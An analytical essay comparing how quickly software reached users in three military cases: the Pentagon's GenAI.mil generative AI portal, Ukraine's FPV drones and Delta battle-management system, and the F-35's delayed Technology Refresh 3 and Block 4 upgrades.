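The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. Staff could use Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work on the computers they already had. The same department takes years to field equipment, but GenAI.mil did not spread slowly, which suggests that military bureaucracy alone does not explain the delay in fielding equipment.

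More than a million people used GenAI.mil in its first two months, out of about three million who had access, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The department had skipped much of the usual preparation. Staff saw a pop-up instructing them to use AI, and some wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The department promised free training at launch, but a week later sources told DefenseScoop that it had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training.

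Orders helped GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, gain users. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to work AI into their routines immediately, and the Navy gave its commands until 30 April to move to the platform, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Few companies can give such orders to their customers. The early user count therefore reflects orders and curiosity as well as the platform's usefulness.

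The next model took much longer. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February 2026, but it did not go live until 31 August, nearly seven months later. The delay may have come from contracts, engineering or security authorisation.

Engineering and authorisation explain the delay better than the main contract, which came too early. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) dates that contract, OpenAI's Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, to June 2025. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version for sensitive documents began in February, and the launch followed months of security testing. Engineers had to build an environment separate from the commercial product, find computing power for it and keep track of users' security conditions. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds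 such environments, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

That description comes from a former official who worked on such tests, so it explains the general procedure better than this delay. In June, an OpenAI official still expected a launch in early July. Nobody has publicly explained the further delay of nearly two months, or said how much of the total time was spent building and how much checking.

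A dispute over contract terms, rather than a technical problem, derailed the Pentagon's plans to add Anthropic's Claude to its generative AI portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Anthropic wanted terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

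Software can therefore spread almost instantly inside a security boundary but take months to cross it, and the delay may recur at the next boundary. Secret and top-secret work needs isolated clouds that only the military can use, as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explains in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that could take over some of its authorisation paperwork, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. If the agents work, they will speed up one of the steps that delay software.

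ChatGPT was slow to arrive, but when it did, everyone on the portal got access at once. The benefit probably rose less than access did, because staff already had Gemini. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text.

### User counts and military effect

The official user counts measure different things. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) gives 1.2 million separate users in April. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but later that month the Department of War said only that over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal, a cumulative total that includes anyone who tried it once in December. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reports a weekly figure from September, which is much better evidence of continuing use.

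The portal gained its first million users in two months, so it gained at least half a million in one of them. That is at least a quarter of the two million users reported in September, which gives a sharpness of at least 25% on a monthly count, but only for access. The increase may also be smaller than it looks. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December, but an earlier Air Force system, NIPRGPT, had reached 700,000 users before it closed that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Many of the portal's users may have moved from NIPRGPT.

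Evidence of what users achieved is much weaker. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks, a task that traditionally took a much larger staff six to nine months. If the comparison is fair, the work went roughly four to six times faster. But the Pentagon chose the example and has not published a comparable order written without AI, or a count of the errors in each.

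Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. His point is reasonable for the department as a whole, but less so for single tasks, which the department could time.

None of these figures measures an effect in battle. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not intend to use the portal's models for combat. Faster paperwork might still help an army fight, for instance by getting spare parts to a unit sooner, but nobody has shown how large that effect is.

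The Pentagon has also found that giving people access to AI is not enough. Its GenAI.mil Task Force places technical experts inside operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to fit AI into the units' work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). At Fort Campbell, the team worked in a tent beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent for a cyber task. The team's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said the agent cut the task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

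The team then asked the cyber officers it had worked with to help spread the agent to others. Another unit can get a copy in minutes, but it still needs somebody who understands both the task and the tool, and such people are scarce. By June, 50,000 staff had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and others were on a waiting list.

Oversight has lagged too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. People still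 logged in to the software despite what looks like a shortage of organisational capital.

The task force could measure its effect with little extra work. If more units want its help than it can visit, it could choose the order of visits at random and compare how long the same tasks take in units it has visited and units still waiting.

### Ukraine's drones and battle software

In Ukraine, both sides test new software and tactics in combat every day. Many of their attacks use small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video. A software change costs almost nothing to copy to other drones, but nearly every attack uses up a drone.

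The supply of drones therefore depended on factories. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, or 375,000 a month. Makers on both sides relied heavily on Chinese parts, and China tightened its export controls on some of them in 2024. Every workshop could receive a better program within a day and still lack the motors to build drones.

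Pilots also need training. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that new FPV pilots trained for about five weeks and that the drones were hard to fly even then. By his count, 43% of his unit's sorties hit their target, and the rate was lower counting missions aborted before launch. Nearby units also had to share a few radio channels, so they often could not fly at the same time. His figures cover only one unit, but Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, report in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the pilot's skill.

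Feedback is fast because a pilot usually sees on video whether the drone reached its target. Since 2025, Ukrainian units have also been able to earn points by submitting footage of confirmed hits, and spend those points on equipment in an online market. Successful units get more drones, and manufacturers learn which models units want. But the scheme rewards damage that a camera can record, so a unit that blocks a road and deters an attack may earn less than one that destroys a lorry.

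The enemy learns as quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that the effectiveness of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, had fallen in Ukraine from 70% to 6% within several months as Russia improved its jamming. If those percentages are hit rates, gunners went from needing about 1.4 shells per hit to nearly 17. Patt said a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks, though that is a rule of thumb rather than a measured average.

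Drones went through a similar exchange. Both armies jammed each other's radio links, so engineers changed frequencies or added software to guide the last part of the flight. In 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine then built its own. The cables can snag, and the spools add weight and cost, so ordinary radio drones remained in use.

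Frequent updates can matter a great deal in such a contest without producing lasting progress. Suppose an updated drone hits 80% of the time, and countermeasures halve that rate every four weeks. If engineers restore it to 80% every four weeks, the hit rate averages about 58%. If they restore it only every 16 weeks, it averages about 27%. The faster side's drones hit about twice as often, but never more often than they did on the first day. Someone who saw only the number of updates would think the drones were improving rapidly.

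Enemy countermeasures are less likely to make battle-management software obsolete. Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared map, so that a unit that finds a target can pass it to one able to hit it. The enemy can attack Delta's communications or steal users' passwords, but jamming one frequency does not make the shared map obsolete. Volunteers had worked on Delta for years before the government formally approved it in February 2023. Although Ukraine was fighting for survival and paid no price per copy, the defence ministry was still extending Delta through the armed forces in 2025.

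The overall effect of drones in Ukraine was large but gradual. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones by early 2025. Yet neither army used them to achieve a breakthrough like Germany's in 1940, partly because drones on both sides made it dangerous to mass vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Russia gained about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, or 0.7% of Ukraine.

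Some local effects were much more sudden. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries hidden deep inside Russia and struck several bomber bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Small drones were familiar by then, but this way of using them was a surprise. Nearly all the operation's effect came in one day, though President Volodymyr Zelensky said it had taken more than 18 months to prepare.

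Russia had a local success in its Kursk region, where its drones attacked the few roads supplying Ukrainian troops. In March 2025, Ukraine lost most of the land it still held there within about two weeks. Russia also had many more soldiers in the area, including North Koreans, so the drones were not the only cause.

The war in Ukraine therefore mostly shows many small reversals, with a few sudden blows. It cannot show how much of this came from software, because shortages of artillery shells pushed Ukraine towards drones, and radios, tactics and pilots' experience changed along with the software.

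### The F-35's upgrades

F-35 pilots already have the aircraft, the doctrine and the training. Their main upgrade since 2023 has depended on Technology Refresh 3, a package of a new processor, more memory, a new cockpit display and the software to run them. Many of the new weapons and sensors in Block 4, a larger set of improvements, require that package.

In July 2023, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s with the package because its software was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets and parked them. A year later, the Pentagon began accepting the jets with interim software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

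According to the GAO's September 2025 report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days in 2023. The cost of the Block 4 upgrade has risen by more than $6 billion. It was originally due in 2026, but the programme now plans to finish a smaller version in 2031 at the earliest.

Free copying did very little to speed up the F-35 upgrade. Lockheed could load the interim software into one parked jet after another once it existed, but the wait for it had held up finished aircraft worth billions of dollars for a year. Older F-35s cannot use the full upgrade until mechanics fit the new hardware. A software fault can kill a pilot, so engineers have to test each version in simulators and then in flight. The programme once planned a new version every six months, but later moved to about one a year.

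The F-35 delays show that software can be the slow step in an upgrade, even though copying it costs nothing. They do not measure how slow software is by itself, because the GAO also found hardware problems and late parts, and the F-35 is an unusually complicated aircraft with a long history of trouble. The delivery dates also do not show how much the upgrade will be worth in a war.

### Comparing the cases

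| | GenAI.mil | Ukraine's drones and Delta | F-35 upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying cost | Very low for each user, but each new model needs a secure environment | Very low for software, but most FPV attacks use up a drone | Very low for software, but each copy needs an aircraft with the right processor |
| Training | Many people began without formal training | About five weeks for a new FPV pilot, then constant adaptation | Crews know the aircraft but must learn the changes |
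| Feedback | Daily office use, with few published measurements | Daily combat, often on video | Simulators and flight tests, with combat much rarer |
| Opponent | None in ordinary office work | Finds countermeasures within weeks or months | Can improve its defences during the delay |
| Speed | A million users in two months; speed of the effect unknown | Weeks for some changes, years for the whole force | Several years behind schedule |
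| Sharpness | High for access, unknown for effect | Low along most of the front, high in a few surprise attacks | A year's halt, then an interim release; combat effect unknown |

GenAI.mil and the F-35 belong to the same department, so a slow bureaucracy alone cannot explain why GenAI.mil spread in weeks and the F-35 fell years behind. Two likely reasons are that the F-35 needs new hardware and that its software failures are more serious, since a bad flight program can destroy an aircraft and a bad draft only wastes an afternoon. Comparing the two cases cannot show how much each reason matters, because the F-35 has both problems. ChatGPT's delay suggests that checking can slow deployment even when each user doesn't need new hardware, though that delay lasted months rather than years.

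The effect of an opponent is easiest to see within the Ukrainian case. The Excalibur shell lost most of its effectiveness in a few months because the Russians changed their jamming. Neither the shell nor its crews' training had got worse.
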